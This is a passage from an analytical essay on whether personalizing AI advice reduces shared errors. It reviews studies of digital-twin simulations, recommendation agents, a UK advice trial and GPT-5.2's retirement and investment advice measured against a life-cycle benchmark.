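*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) found a different kind of individual difference in PRISM, in how people use the rating scale. Some use the whole scale and others stay near the top. PEBS corrects for this by stretching and shifting the reward model's scores for each person. It balances a person's own ratings against the population average with the same formula as the weight w above, so someone with few or erratic ratings stays close to the average. The typical error in predicting a rating fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale.

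The correction didn't change which answers the model would recommend. Stretching and shifting one person's scores keeps them in the same order, so the model picked the preferred answer in 68.3% of cases with or without the correction. A developer who reported only the smaller prediction error could call this successful personalization, even though no user's advice would change. Raj also checked whether six characteristics, such as age, education and politics, could replace the individual corrections. Only gender had a clear effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in how generously people rate.

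### Learning from how things turned out

All these systems learn from what people like when they read an answer. A saver may like advice that is bad for her, and if many savers like the same bad advice, their ratings share the same mistake. In their paper on PRISM, Kirk and colleagues warn that people who are short-sighted or lack information can have preferences that conflict with their interests. *Position* (2026), which argues for models that serve users' well-being, points out that developers mostly train on judgements from a single session and rarely measure longer-term outcomes.

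Later outcomes can reveal faults in an AI adviser that user profiles don't show. *RLHS* (2025) reports an experiment in which people used a chatbot to decide whether to buy a product. They rated their satisfaction right after deciding and again after learning more about how the purchase would turn out. One version of the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, and another on ratings that took simulated consequences into account. The first version scored slightly higher on immediate satisfaction, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have preferred it.

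*Learning through Discernment* (2026) recommends trusting a user's judgment only when she can check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. It also suggests learning from what people do, since a polite user may thank the model for a useless recommendation but won't buy the product. A returned purchase or cancelled booking may later reveal a mistake she couldn't see at the time.

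Outcomes reduce a shared error most if the developer pools them. If savers in Case B at w = 0.75 eventually find out what would have been best for them and report it, one report reduces the variance of the developer's uncertainty about c from 25 to 12.5, and n reports reduce it to 25/(n + 1). After 100 reports, the developer can correct the model for everyone and leave a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The high correlation helps because each report is informative about everybody else's error. If the system instead keeps each report in that user's own memory, each of a million users could correct half of the shared error in their own advice, but a new user would still get all of it.

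The developer still has to measure the right outcomes, because reports that cover only wealth at retirement will seem to confirm a model that ignores sleepless nights. The calculation also assumes that the reports are independent once c is known. Savings reports aren't, because people who followed the advice over the same thirty years lived through the same markets. If shares did unusually well, nearly every report would show that the saver would have done better by holding more of them, and a million reports would contain little more information about future returns than a few hundred.

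## How much personal data changes a model's predictions and choices

A user's details can override a model's faulty default only if the model gives them enough weight. Researchers can test this by giving a model information about a real person and asking it to predict her answer to a new question. Her actual answer serves as θᵢ, which is usually unknown when people ask for advice. Prediction differs from advice because the answer someone would give may not be the one that would serve her best. But a model that can't tell two people apart when it predicts their opinions probably won't do much better when it advises them.

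### Simulated people with 500 answers each

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", language models instructed to answer as one particular person. Each twin received more than 500 of that person's earlier answers, on topics such as personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people and compared their answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article. The main results come from the 14 April 2025 version of GPT-4.1.

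| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, as a proportion of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, the twins would be off by 1.51 points on average, compared with 1.60 for the same model without personal information and 2.23 for random answers. The model without personal information therefore achieved nearly 90% of the twins' improvement over random answers. The difference in accuracy between using 500 answers and using 14 demographic facts was small enough to be chance.

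Accuracy can't distinguish shared from user-specific error. A miss of one point counts the same whether everyone's answer is too high or half are too high and half too low. The correlation shows how well the twins reproduce differences between people on a given question, and by this measure the 500 answers helped more. But it ignores shared error completely, because it would stay the same if every twin's answer rose by a point. (The model without personal information scores above zero only because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

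A third figure directly measures c, the shared error for one question. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues compared the twins' average answer with the real people's average answer. The two differed by an average of 0.352 standard deviations, ignoring direction, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. These gaps remained even though the model had read more than 500 answers from each person.

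These figures also give a rough idea of how much of the error is shared. Suppose people's answers to a question have a standard deviation of 1 and the twins' answers have a standard deviation of s. If Δ is the gap between the averages and r is the correlation, then

mean squared error = Δ² + (1 + s² − 2rs)

The first term is the shared part and the rest is user-specific. With Δ = 0.352 and r = 0.197, the shared part is 0.124 and the total is between 1.09 and 1.73 for any s from 0 to 1, so only about 7 to 11% of the error is shared. But averaging does not reduce this part, and Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer is about as accurate as the average of ten real people, though the exact figure from 0.352 is eight. The invented adviser with ρ = 0.1 had a similar effective number of independent errors.

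### The right order at the wrong level

To explain how personal data can improve correlation but not accuracy, Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins with full data might answer 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order, but each answer is still one point off.

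The errors are +1 and −1 with demographics alone, but both are +1 with full data. The answers then differ but have the same error, like the tailored advice to savers A and B. On the real question that the example is based on, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

The study describes five distortions in the twins' answers, and two of them, ideological bias and hyper-rationality, are errors the twins share. Compared with the real people, the twins trusted others more, were more willing to pay taxes for health care, and objected less to algorithmic hiring and online targeting. They also showed near-perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer and lacked some typical human inconsistencies. An adviser that assumed people were this rational might recommend a cheap contract with hidden surcharges to everyone, expecting them to spot the surcharges.

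*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) also found hyper-rationality, in a pensions study that simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain. When the model had only seven demographic facts about each person, it answered too many financial questions correctly and too rarely said "don't know". Its answers to subjective questions also tended towards the population average. Adding about 175 of each person's survey answers reduced both problems but eliminated neither.

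Peng and colleagues describe two other distortions in the mega-study that depend on the group. One is stereotyping, in which the twins rely too heavily on demographics. The answers of twins with full data differed on average by 0.132 of the scale from those of twins with demographics alone, but by 0.252 from those of the real people. The other is representation bias, in which the twins are more accurate for some groups, in this case people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious attendance. An adviser with the same bias would make larger errors for the groups it represents badly, though not necessarily in one direction.

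The remaining distortion, insufficient individuation, means the twins stay too close to the default. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers the model gave without personal information (0.175 of the scale away) than to the real people's. As in the World Values Survey experiment, though, a good guesser with weak information would show the same pattern. With a correlation of 0.2, the predictions with the smallest squared error would vary only a fifth as much as people's answers. The spread of people's answers, which Peng and colleagues propose as a benchmark for progress, is therefore a poor target.

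GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the participants' earlier data did not improve on the overall results of GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero. The correlation for that model was only 0.232.

### Two ways to compute a correlation

An earlier study with simulated people had reported much better results, including a far higher correlation. Peng and colleagues point out that the two studies computed the correlation differently. For each question, the mega-study correlates people's answers with the model's across people, whereas the earlier study correlated them across questions for each person.

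Suppose people rate the importance of family, work and politics out of ten, and most answers are close to 9, 7 and 3. If a model answers 9, 7 and 3 for everybody, its answers will correlate highly with nearly every person's across the three questions, although it can't tell people apart. On each question, its correlation across people counts as zero. The World Values Survey experiment also correlated answers across questions, which helps explain how one model there scored 0.599 with no profile.

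The two methods also differ in which shared errors they can detect. If the model rates politics at 8 for everybody, its correlation with most people across questions will fall, but the correlation across people on the politics question won't change. So a correlation across questions can reveal some shared errors, but it also rises when the model correctly predicts how people in general answer.

### The interview study

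The earlier study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), used an AI to interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The researchers then gave the transcripts to a language model and asked it to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as each person would.

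In the original analysis, which used GPT-4o, the simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is relative because people don't always give the same answers when they retake the survey. Simulations given only demographics reached about 70% on the same measure.

Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They also added survey answers to the information they gave the model, leaving out the answers it had to predict.

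| Source of the answers | Share of answers that match the person's own |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Relative accuracy makes weak methods look strong. Dividing by 79.5% gives 87% for the interviews, but also 75% for using the same list of most common answers for everyone. The interviews and surveys still clearly helped, since the full information improved on that list by more than 13 percentage points, while demographics improved on it by only about one.

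The new analysis also measures shared error. When the model was given demographics, its average answer to a question was off by 0.31 standard deviations, close to the 0.352 in the mega-study. When it was given interviews and survey answers, its average answer was off by 0.16. The same model produced both sets of answers, so the extra information about individuals must have removed about half of the shared error. By the conversion used above, the average of the simulated answers went from being as accurate as the average of ten real people to as accurate as the average of about 40.

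This is the best evidence so far for the hopeful view's claim that information about users displaces a default. It doesn't show whether the other half came from the prior about users, as in Case A of the savings example, or entered afterwards, as in Case B.

Park and colleagues also checked whether the simulations still resembled a generic model more than the person, a pattern that Peng and colleagues called insufficient individuation. Simulations based on demographics matched the answers of a model without personal information 75% of the time and the person's own answers 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, the pattern reversed, as the match with the generic model fell to 64% and the match with the person rose to 73%.

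Part of the difference between the two studies may come from the newer model, since the same interviews and survey answers removed a smaller proportion of the shared error with GPT-4o. The questions matter too. Park and colleagues report that the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten, even after the researchers had removed questions that duplicated parts of the interview. Many of the mega-study's outcomes were reactions to new material, and earlier answers presumably reveal less about those.

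The results for economic games support this explanation. Participants played five games for real money, such as one in which they decided how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Predictions based on interviews and survey answers had an average error of 0.29 of the scale, no better than the 0.27 with demographics or the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulated players leaned too far towards the choice that earns the most money, and more information about each person didn't change this. When the researchers retrained a smaller model on other participants' interviews, surveys and choices, the simulated players became too generous instead. An adviser that learned about people from surveys might similarly predict a client's opinions well but not what she would do with her own money.

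Three of the authors founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Answers that almost settle the question

Researchers and companies seldom have a two-hour interview with each person, but many have years of survey answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, June 2026) tested three freely downloadable models on such data from 500 people in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. Each model received up to 766 of a person's answers and predicted that person's answers to 183 other questions.

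Personal data made a much bigger difference than in the mega-study. The accuracy of one model, Qwen 3, was 0.65 to 0.66 without personal data, 0.706 with demographics, and 0.762 with all 766 answers. The correlation across people rose from 0.265 with demographics to 0.504 with all the answers, and to 0.590 when the model reasoned before it replied. The last figure is about three times the mega-study's 0.197, which was computed in the same way.

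Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German survey reveals more about individuals per question. Its subject matter probably explains much of this, since more than half of the 183 questions concerned migration, housing or work, and fewer than 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. The researchers drew these questions at random from the same survey as the information they gave the models. They removed near-duplicates, but someone's other answers about her job will still reveal the answers to many of the questions about it. The borrower who mentions her 19% loan helps the model in much the same way.

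The gains were also largest where the default was worst. The researchers divided the questions into three groups by how well Qwen 3 had done without personal data. Going from demographics to all the answers raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest questions but by 2.2 on the easiest, where the usual answer was already right for most people. We would expect this if personal details displace a default. But a question can be hard because the default is biased or because people differ a lot, and the study doesn't report how far the average answers were off. So the gains may have come from reducing shared error, user-specific error or both.

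A realistic spread of answers does not show that a model predicts people accurately. Across all the versions tested, the standard deviation of Qwen 3's answers averaged 99% of that of people's answers, compared with 88% for Gemma 4 and 107% for Ministral 3. Ministral 3, whose answers varied the most, was the least accurate of the three.

### When an agent chooses for the user

In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that make choices on people's behalf. They measured the distinctiveness of each person's choices, meaning how unpopular those choices are with everyone else, and their variety. Someone who watches only obscure horror films has distinctive tastes without much variety.

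Study 1 used data from 1,000 American Facebook users. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages, either as a generic agent or as a personalized one that was given the user's age and gender, ten pages they followed and a short summary of their posts. The baseline was a random pick from each pair. In Study 2, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150 titles each. Two agents based on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number of titles for each person. The personalized agent had a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history.

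In the table, d is the difference between the agents' average choice and the human baseline average, in standard deviations.

| | Study 1, generic agent | Study 1, personalized agent | Study 2, generic agent | Study 2, personalized agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | about 0 |
| Psychological variety | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

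(In Study 1, psychological variety is how much the chosen pages differ in the personalities of their followers. In Study 2, it is how far apart the titles are in a numerical representation of their content.)

In the Facebook study, personalization reduced the tendency to favor popular pages by more than half. The study doesn't measure error, because users already followed both pages in every pair. For example, if a user follows both Eminem and Edith Piaf, who had 12,353 and 69 followers in the data, an agent that picks Eminem has chosen the more popular page, but not one the user dislikes.

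Study 2 is more informative, since people made their own choices from the same catalogue. Missing someone's favourite film isn't much of a mistake if the agent picks another she would enjoy. But if people's own choices are the standard for how popular their films should be, each agent makes an error that is shared across users. The generic agent's choices are much too popular on average. Personalization replaced that error with a smaller one in the opposite direction, so the personalized agent's choices are too obscure on average.

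Matz and colleagues also found that people with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices from their personalized agents. The main exception was an agent that could see what the person had chosen in the same category, especially when it made all its choices at once. So an agent's choices can make users look very different from one another without reflecting which users differ or how they differ.

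The loss of variety may also be an error that users share. An agent that always picks what is most typical of a person narrows that person's choices, whatever their tastes. If people value an occasional film unlike those they usually watch, the agent makes the same mistake with all of them. More data about their usual choices could make this mistake worse, and the loss of variety did increase when the researchers gave the agents such data.

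### Whether people follow tailored advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a randomized trial to test what people do with personal advice, which predictions and film choices don't show. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had most of the 2,302 participants in the UK discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The rest talked about hobbies.

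The trial compared personalized with generic advice. In half of the advice conditions, the model was given the participant's demographics and questionnaire answers, including some about the topic she had chosen. Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of people with personalized advice said they had followed it, compared with 73.6% of those with generic advice. Personalized advice also led to slightly better well-being at that point than generic advice did, but no better than in the group that had only talked about hobbies.

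The researchers found no difference between the conditions in how often the model produced harmful advice. But only 22 participants would have seen a potentially harmful message without the trial's safety filter, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The researchers also didn't compare the advice with what would have been best for each person, so the trial can't show whether personalization changed the shared error.

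Luettgau and colleagues' findings suggest that personalization can increase the effect of an error without changing the error itself. As a simplification, suppose that people who follow the advice act on the whole error and everyone else ignores it. The average shift in behaviour is then the shared error multiplied by the proportion of people who follow the advice. When that proportion rises from 73.6% to 77.7%, the shared error has to fall by about 5% to keep the shift the same. Interviews and survey answers reduced it by far more in Park and colleagues' simulations. But if the model is wrong about visa processing times, personalization doesn't reduce the shared error at all, and about 6% more people apply too late. The effect could be larger for chatbots that remember months of conversations, since Luettgau and colleagues gave the model little information about each person.

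## Shared and individual errors in AI financial advice

Luettgau and colleagues knew whether people had followed the advice, but not what would have been best for them. Advice about saving and investing is easier to check, because economists can calculate a best answer once they specify a saver's goals and the risks she faces. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.2's advice with the results of a life-cycle model, which calculates how much a person should spend, save and invest at each age.

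### 952 sets of prompts and 1,000 simulated lives

The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write three prompts for an AI adviser and kept the 952 sets that passed their checks. The first prompt described the person's finances, the second asked how much to spend over the coming year, and the third asked how to divide savings between shares and safer options. The sets averaged 97 words, and fewer than half mentioned a dollar amount.

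The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Each year, the simulation assigns each person the prompts of a survey respondent with a similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the respondent's figures with the person's own. GPT-5.2 answers in at most 200 words. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the answer into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of asset: cash and bonds, diversified share funds, individual shares, and other risky assets such as gold and crypto. The simulation then draws the person's income for the next year, any job loss and the returns on their savings.

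For the benchmark, the same people have the same luck with jobs and markets, but the life-cycle model makes their choices. It maximizes the expected sum, over the years of a person's life, of

βᵗ · xₜ^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here xₜ is her spending in year t, β is the weight she gives next year's satisfaction relative to this year's, and γ is her aversion to risk. The model's choice serves as the best advice, θᵢ.

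The March 2026 version follows a simulated 22-year-old woman who earns $29,480 and has no savings. Her prompts came from a 23-year-old earning about $30,000 who wanted to start investing, "preferably slow gain". GPT-5.2 told her to put $1,000 aside first and then build an emergency fund worth three to six months of essential expenses. It recommended saving 15 to 30% of her income and investing in a fund that tracks the whole share market, or in one that moves from shares to bonds as she ages. GPT-5 Mini used the middle of the range, 22.5%, so she saved $6,633 and spent $22,847. It put $1,000 of the savings in cash and $5,633 in shares. A year later, she earned $36,528 and had $7,267.

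The July 2026 version uses a different example, a 26-year-old who earns $68,810 and has saved $24,380. He asks how to go out more without sacrificing his savings, and where to put money now that interest rates are falling. He too is advised to keep an emergency fund of three to six months' expenses, invest 15 to 25% of his income and buy broad index funds. The advice to him also includes a separate account for fun. The core advice is nearly the same for both savers, even though they asked quite different questions.

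### Common advice that is probably right

Similar answers are a problem only if they are wrong. Terms about ready cash, such as "emergency fund", appear in 84% of GPT-5.2's answers but in only 6% of people's prompts, so the model evidently advises almost everyone to keep ready cash, whether or not they ask about it. But an emergency fund is presumably a good idea for most of the respondents with less than $10,000 in financial wealth, who made up more than 20% of every age group.

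Much of the other common advice also improves on what people do now. A third of respondents owned no shares, but nearly everyone who follows the advice in the simulation ends up owning some. Almost all of them have more than $10,000 by age 30. Their risky investments are mostly in diversified funds, and the proportion of their savings in shares falls after about 45, as it should under the life-cycle model.

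The advice also varies with people's concerns, usually in a sensible direction. When a prompt mentions inflation or a possible recession, the recommended saving rate rises by about 4 percentage points and the share of savings in equities falls by 2 points. When a prompt mentions financial hardship, the recommended saving rate falls by about 10 points.

Two other studies examined how far such adjustments go. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 models for portfolios for 64 investor profiles and found that the models could generally take important characteristics into account. *One Size Fits None* gave GPT-4o 1,000 invented client profiles and found that it relied on simple rules, much like a decision tree. These findings are compatible, because a decision tree responds to some characteristics, for example by separating cautious clients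 from bold ones, but treats everyone on the same branch alike. If the recommendation for a branch is wrong on average, the clients on that branch share a group error.

### Departures from the benchmark

The table compares employed people who follow the advice with the same people in the life-cycle model.

| Age | Savings in shares, with advice | Savings in shares, life-cycle model | Yearly spending, with advice | Yearly spending, life-cycle model |
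|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–29 | 45% | 86% | $34,600 | $25,500 |
| 30–39 | 69% | 97% | $47,800 | $43,500 |
| 40–49 | 73% | 82% | $53,900 | $64,900 |
| 50–59 | 66% | 67% | $54,900 | $85,800 |
| 60–64 | 59% | 57% | $53,400 | $99,200 |

By this standard, the advice leaves people in their twenties with 41 points too little in shares, while people in their fifties have almost exactly the right amount. An auditor who looked only at older clients would find no shared error in the portfolios. The gap among the young arises partly because the advice has them build up cash first, so one rule given to nearly everyone produces a large error in one age group and hardly any in another. (These differences build up over time. By 60, the two versions of a person have made different choices for decades and no longer have the same savings.)

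But it isn't clear that young people hold too little in shares. Standard life-cycle models imply very high shareholdings early in life, but Choukhmane and colleagues note that this changes if investing has a fixed cost or if people's wages tend to fall when the share market does. Even so, King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* warns investors and regulators not to mistake caution for suitability. The warning is based on a study that mainly concerned wealthy investors in hypothetical scenarios.

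The researchers identify several other departures, including too much patience. They searched for the values of β and γ that bring the life-cycle model's choices closest to the advice, and the best fit for β was 1.034. A person with that value would give satisfaction forty years from now almost four times the weight of satisfaction today. Most economists would call this implausible, so a shared error remains even when the advice is judged by the preferences that fit it best.

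A second departure is that the advice relies on simple rules. In the simulation, 31% of recommended saving rates are multiples of 10%, and more than 98% of recommended retirement withdrawals are at or below 4% of the person's savings. Financial advisers often use 4% as a rule of thumb. Almost nobody in the life-cycle model withdraws so little, so retirees who follow the advice spend too little by that standard.

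The AI also advises people to cut spending too sharply when they lose their jobs. Their income falls by about half, and recommended spending falls by a similar percentage, even for people with plenty of savings. In the life-cycle model, these people draw on their savings and their spending barely falls.

Finally, the advice lets portfolios drift. Suppose one saver should hold 60% in shares and another 40%, and shares rise by 30% while their other savings stay level. If neither rebalances, the first ends up with 66% and the second with 46%. The two portfolios are still 20 points apart, but both now hold about 6 points too much in shares. After a 30% fall, they would hold 8 or 9 points too little. GPT-5.2 tends to advise people on where to put new savings and seldom tells them to rebalance what they already have, so the changes in its recommended portfolios follow this drift almost one for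 one, whereas ordinary households undo about half of it. This error affects all savers in the same direction at the same time, but the direction changes with the market, so the error might almost disappear when averaged over many years.

### The same departures in other models

The March version of the paper checked the results with Gemini 3 Flash, and the July version added GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model. Both gave similar advice, with the same simple rules, sharp cuts after job loss, and drifting portfolios. The best-fitting β was 1.054 for Gemini and 1.032 for GPT-5.6 Terra, whose advice implied almost as much patience as the older OpenAI model's.

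An error that all models make appears in the mean of c, not in ρ. If the error concerned retirement withdrawals, a saver who asked a second chatbot to check the first one's advice would probably get the same wrong advice and feel reassured.

However, three models from two companies are a small sample, and the level of risk that models recommend may vary more. *One Advisor for the Whole World* posed the same portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, each in its own language. The advice differed by model but was nearly uniform across countries, although the explanations referred to local circumstances. If those circumstances call for different portfolios, this pattern is consistent with an error that users of the same model share but that varies widely between models.

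### What better prompts correct

Choukhmane and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 with more information. In one test, they added the simulated person's age, income, job and savings to the survey prompts and asked for dollar amounts directly. In another, they replaced the survey prompts with an "academic prompt", which includes the same kind of personal details, the expected returns on investments, an instruction to act in the client's best interest and a mention of training in life-cycle planning. The client in this prompt is single, has no dependents and doesn't care about wealth after death.

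| Departure | Survey prompts | Survey prompts with all personal details | Academic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving rates that are multiples of 10% | 31.0% | 18.7% | Fewer than with survey prompts |
| Retirement withdrawals of 4% or less | 98.3% | 92.4% | Fewer than with survey prompts |
| Spending after job loss | Falls about as much as income | Nearly the same | Falls less and recovers faster |
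| Portfolio drift | Almost one for one | Essentially unchanged | Almost one for one |

Personal details alone made the advice somewhat less dependent on round numbers, but did little to change the recommendation to cut spending after job loss. GPT-5.2 was told that an unemployed person had savings and still recommended that she cut back. *One Advisor for the Whole World* similarly reports that models fail to take a household's balance sheet into account even when the prompt states it. This counts against the hopeful view, because missing facts weren't the main cause of the error.

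The academic prompt produced much better spending advice. People who followed it also spent more of their savings in retirement, and the best-fitting β fell to 0.990, a fairly ordinary value. Because personal details alone had made so little difference, most of this improvement must come from the rest of the prompt, which is the same for every client. A developer could put much of that text into a chatbot's standing instructions and reduce the shared error for everyone without personalization. Few users would write it themselves, and Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that regular people don't write prompts the way a finance professor does.

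The statement in the academic prompt that the client doesn't care about wealth after death would have to vary between real users, because it would lead to bad advice for people who want to leave money to their children. A chatbot that asked about this would be tailoring its advice usefully, as with the teacher who states what free summers are worth to her. The experiment changed the whole prompt at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from this statement and how much from the instructions about life-cycle planning.

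Neither kind of prompt reduced portfolio drift. The drift resembles the fault in Case B of the savings example, which enters the advice after the model has taken the saver's details into account. An explicit instruction to consider rebalancing might well fix it, but in the academic prompt the model was only asked whether to transfer money between accounts.

### Differences between groups of users

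To see how the advice differs between groups, the researchers repeated the simulation with prompts from only one group at a time.

| Whose prompts | Wealth at age 60 | Average share of savings in equities | Total saved by age 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | 2.94 points lower | Nearly the same |
| People who got at least one of five financial questions wrong, compared with those who got none wrong | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | 1.64 points lower | Higher |
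| People who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | 0.43 points apart | 4.32% lower |

In this design, a difference between recommendations is close to a difference between errors. The simulated people and their luck are identical in each comparison, and the life-cycle model does not use the prompts, so its choices are the same for both groups. If two prompts lead to different advice for the same person in the same year, the errors must differ by the same amount as the advice.

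But in the life-cycle model, everyone also has the same aversion to risk. Men in the survey were much more likely to mention shares and investment strategies, while women more often mentioned debt and safe savings products. If those women dislike risk more, holding less in shares may suit them better, and the 2.94 points are partly good tailoring. If they are only less used to talking about shares, the advice has left them with less wealth because of the words they used.

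A further experiment reduces this ambiguity by separating the effect of stating a gender from the effect of what men and women write. The researchers took the 83% of prompt sets that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman".

The recommended share of savings in diversified equity funds was 0.96 points lower when a woman had written the prompts than when a man had, whatever the label. It was 0.54 points lower when the label was "woman" than when it was "man", whoever had written the prompts. The two differences add up to 1.50 points in a single year's advice, about a third of it due to the label. The gender label made no difference to holdings of individual shares, gold and crypto. Labels for race had no clear effect on any recommendation, but developers' safeguards are likely to catch a statement like "I am Black", and a name or a dialect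 might have more influence.

The effect of the gender label is the clearest group error in this study. The prompts are otherwise identical, so GPT-5.2 is inferring something about the person from her gender alone, which might be her risk tolerance or job security. The inference could be right on average but would still be wrong for many women, and a woman who mentions her gender in passing can't know that it changed her advice. Other chatbots probably make a similar adjustment, since Choukhmane and colleagues cite a study by Foltyn and Olsson that found an average gender gap of 1.8 points across 33 models.

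### Random variation between answers

Some of the variation in advice between users is unrelated to differences between them. When the researchers sent the same prompt through the whole procedure five times, the recommended share of savings in equities had a median standard deviation of 6.5 points, and recommended yearly spending varied by $3,220. When they kept the written advice fixed and repeated only its translation into numbers, those figures fell to 1.6 points and $335. Most of the variation between runs therefore came from GPT-5.2 writing new advice each time.

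If the answers follow a bell curve, two people with identical finances and prompts would get recommendations about 7 points apart on average. This difference would come from the added random number described in the first section, though they might well mistake it for personalization.

This variation also hides the gender effect from individual users. A shift of 0.54 points is about a twelfth of the standard deviation between repeated answers, so no woman could detect it by asking the same question twice. Across a million women, though, the random variation would move the average by less than 0.01 points, and the whole 0.54 would remain. (The comparison is rough, because the 6.5 points concern all equities in a single piece of advice, while the 0.54 concerns the yearly change in diversified funds.)

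### How much the method adds

The procedure could make advice look more uniform than what users actually get. A 200-word answer leaves little room for anything beyond standard recommendations. Choukhmane and colleagues acknowledge in the March version that they study single prompts instead of conversations. In a conversation, a chatbot can ask about a pension or a sick parent, and it may remember the answer next year. GPT-5.2 also ran with little reasoning effort. The researchers chose this setting mainly for speed and cost, though they say it is close to the ChatGPT default.

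The rules for turning text into numbers also affect the results. GPT-5 Mini replaces every range with its midpoint, so "save 15–25%" becomes 20%, a round number GPT-5.2 didn't write. If an answer recommends a target-date fund without giving a split, the rules assign everyone under 40 the same 90% in shares. Unless an answer states a target split or tells the saver to move money, existing savings stay where they are, which produces drift automatically. If an answer gives no amount to spend or save, the rules set spending equal to income, which would make spending fall with every job loss.

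The researchers' test with direct dollar amounts, which skipped the translation step, resolves much of this worry. The drift and the response to job loss hardly changed. The bunching at round numbers shrank, however, so the rules may have caused part of it.

Individual recommendations are less certain than the averages. The 22-year-old was told to build an emergency fund before investing. At the midpoint of each range in her advice, that fund comes to about $6,900, more than the $6,633 she saves in the first year. A literal reader would put all of that money in a savings account, whereas GPT-5 Mini put 85% of it in shares. The error in one piece of advice can therefore differ greatly in size, and even in sign, depending on how the advice is translated into an allocation.

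The simulation probably also understates how much people's results differ. Each simulated person gets a new respondent's prompts every year, so an odd question affects only one year's advice. A real user who always asks about crypto will keep getting advice about crypto, and her user-specific errors can add up over forty years.

The life-cycle model used as the benchmark also gives no weight to bequests and assumes that people will follow a plan exactly. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may recommend saving too much because people usually save less than they intend to. If so, the advice could be too high for someone who follows it exactly but still help people who fall short of it to save the right amount. The simulated people also can't borrow, though "debt" is one of the most common words in the survey prompts. The benchmark therefore can't be used to judge advice about whether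 to repay a 19% loan, which is the most important question for many real users.

### Human advisers and their clients

Human advisers also give many of their clients similar advice. In *Retail Financial Advice*, a study of Canadian households, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014; final version 2017) found that advisers put clients into similar portfolios regardless of their risk preferences and stage of life. The data covered more than 5,900 advisers and 581,044 clients from 1999 to 2012, according to Alpha Architect's *Retail Financial Advice* (2017).

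Chicago Booth's *Why Financial Advice Isn't Worth the Fees*, citing the 2014 version of the study, reports that clients' characteristics explained about 13% of the variation in portfolio risk, while their advisers explained up to 32%. Much of the advisers' influence reflected personal taste. Advisers who took more risk with their own money also gave their clients riskier portfolios, even after the researchers controlled for differences between clients.

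So a client who leaves a human adviser for a chatbot may not be giving up much individual attention. But clients who move to the same chatbot share one adviser instead of being spread across many. Suppose the errors of two clients with the same adviser have a correlation of 0.32, and different advisers' errors are independent. Each adviser in the data has about 98 clients, whose errors average out only as well as about 3 independent errors would. For all 581,044 clients together, this effective number of independent errors is about 18,000. If a single AI model with the same correlation advised them all, it would be about 3.

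The 32% figure is for portfolios rather than errors, so this is only an illustration. Some clients may also choose an adviser who shares their taste for risk, in which case the similarity partly reflects good advice. The figure of 18,000 is probably too high, because human advisers who learn the same rules of thumb and sell the same funds will make some of the same mistakes.

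## How to measure whether errors are shared

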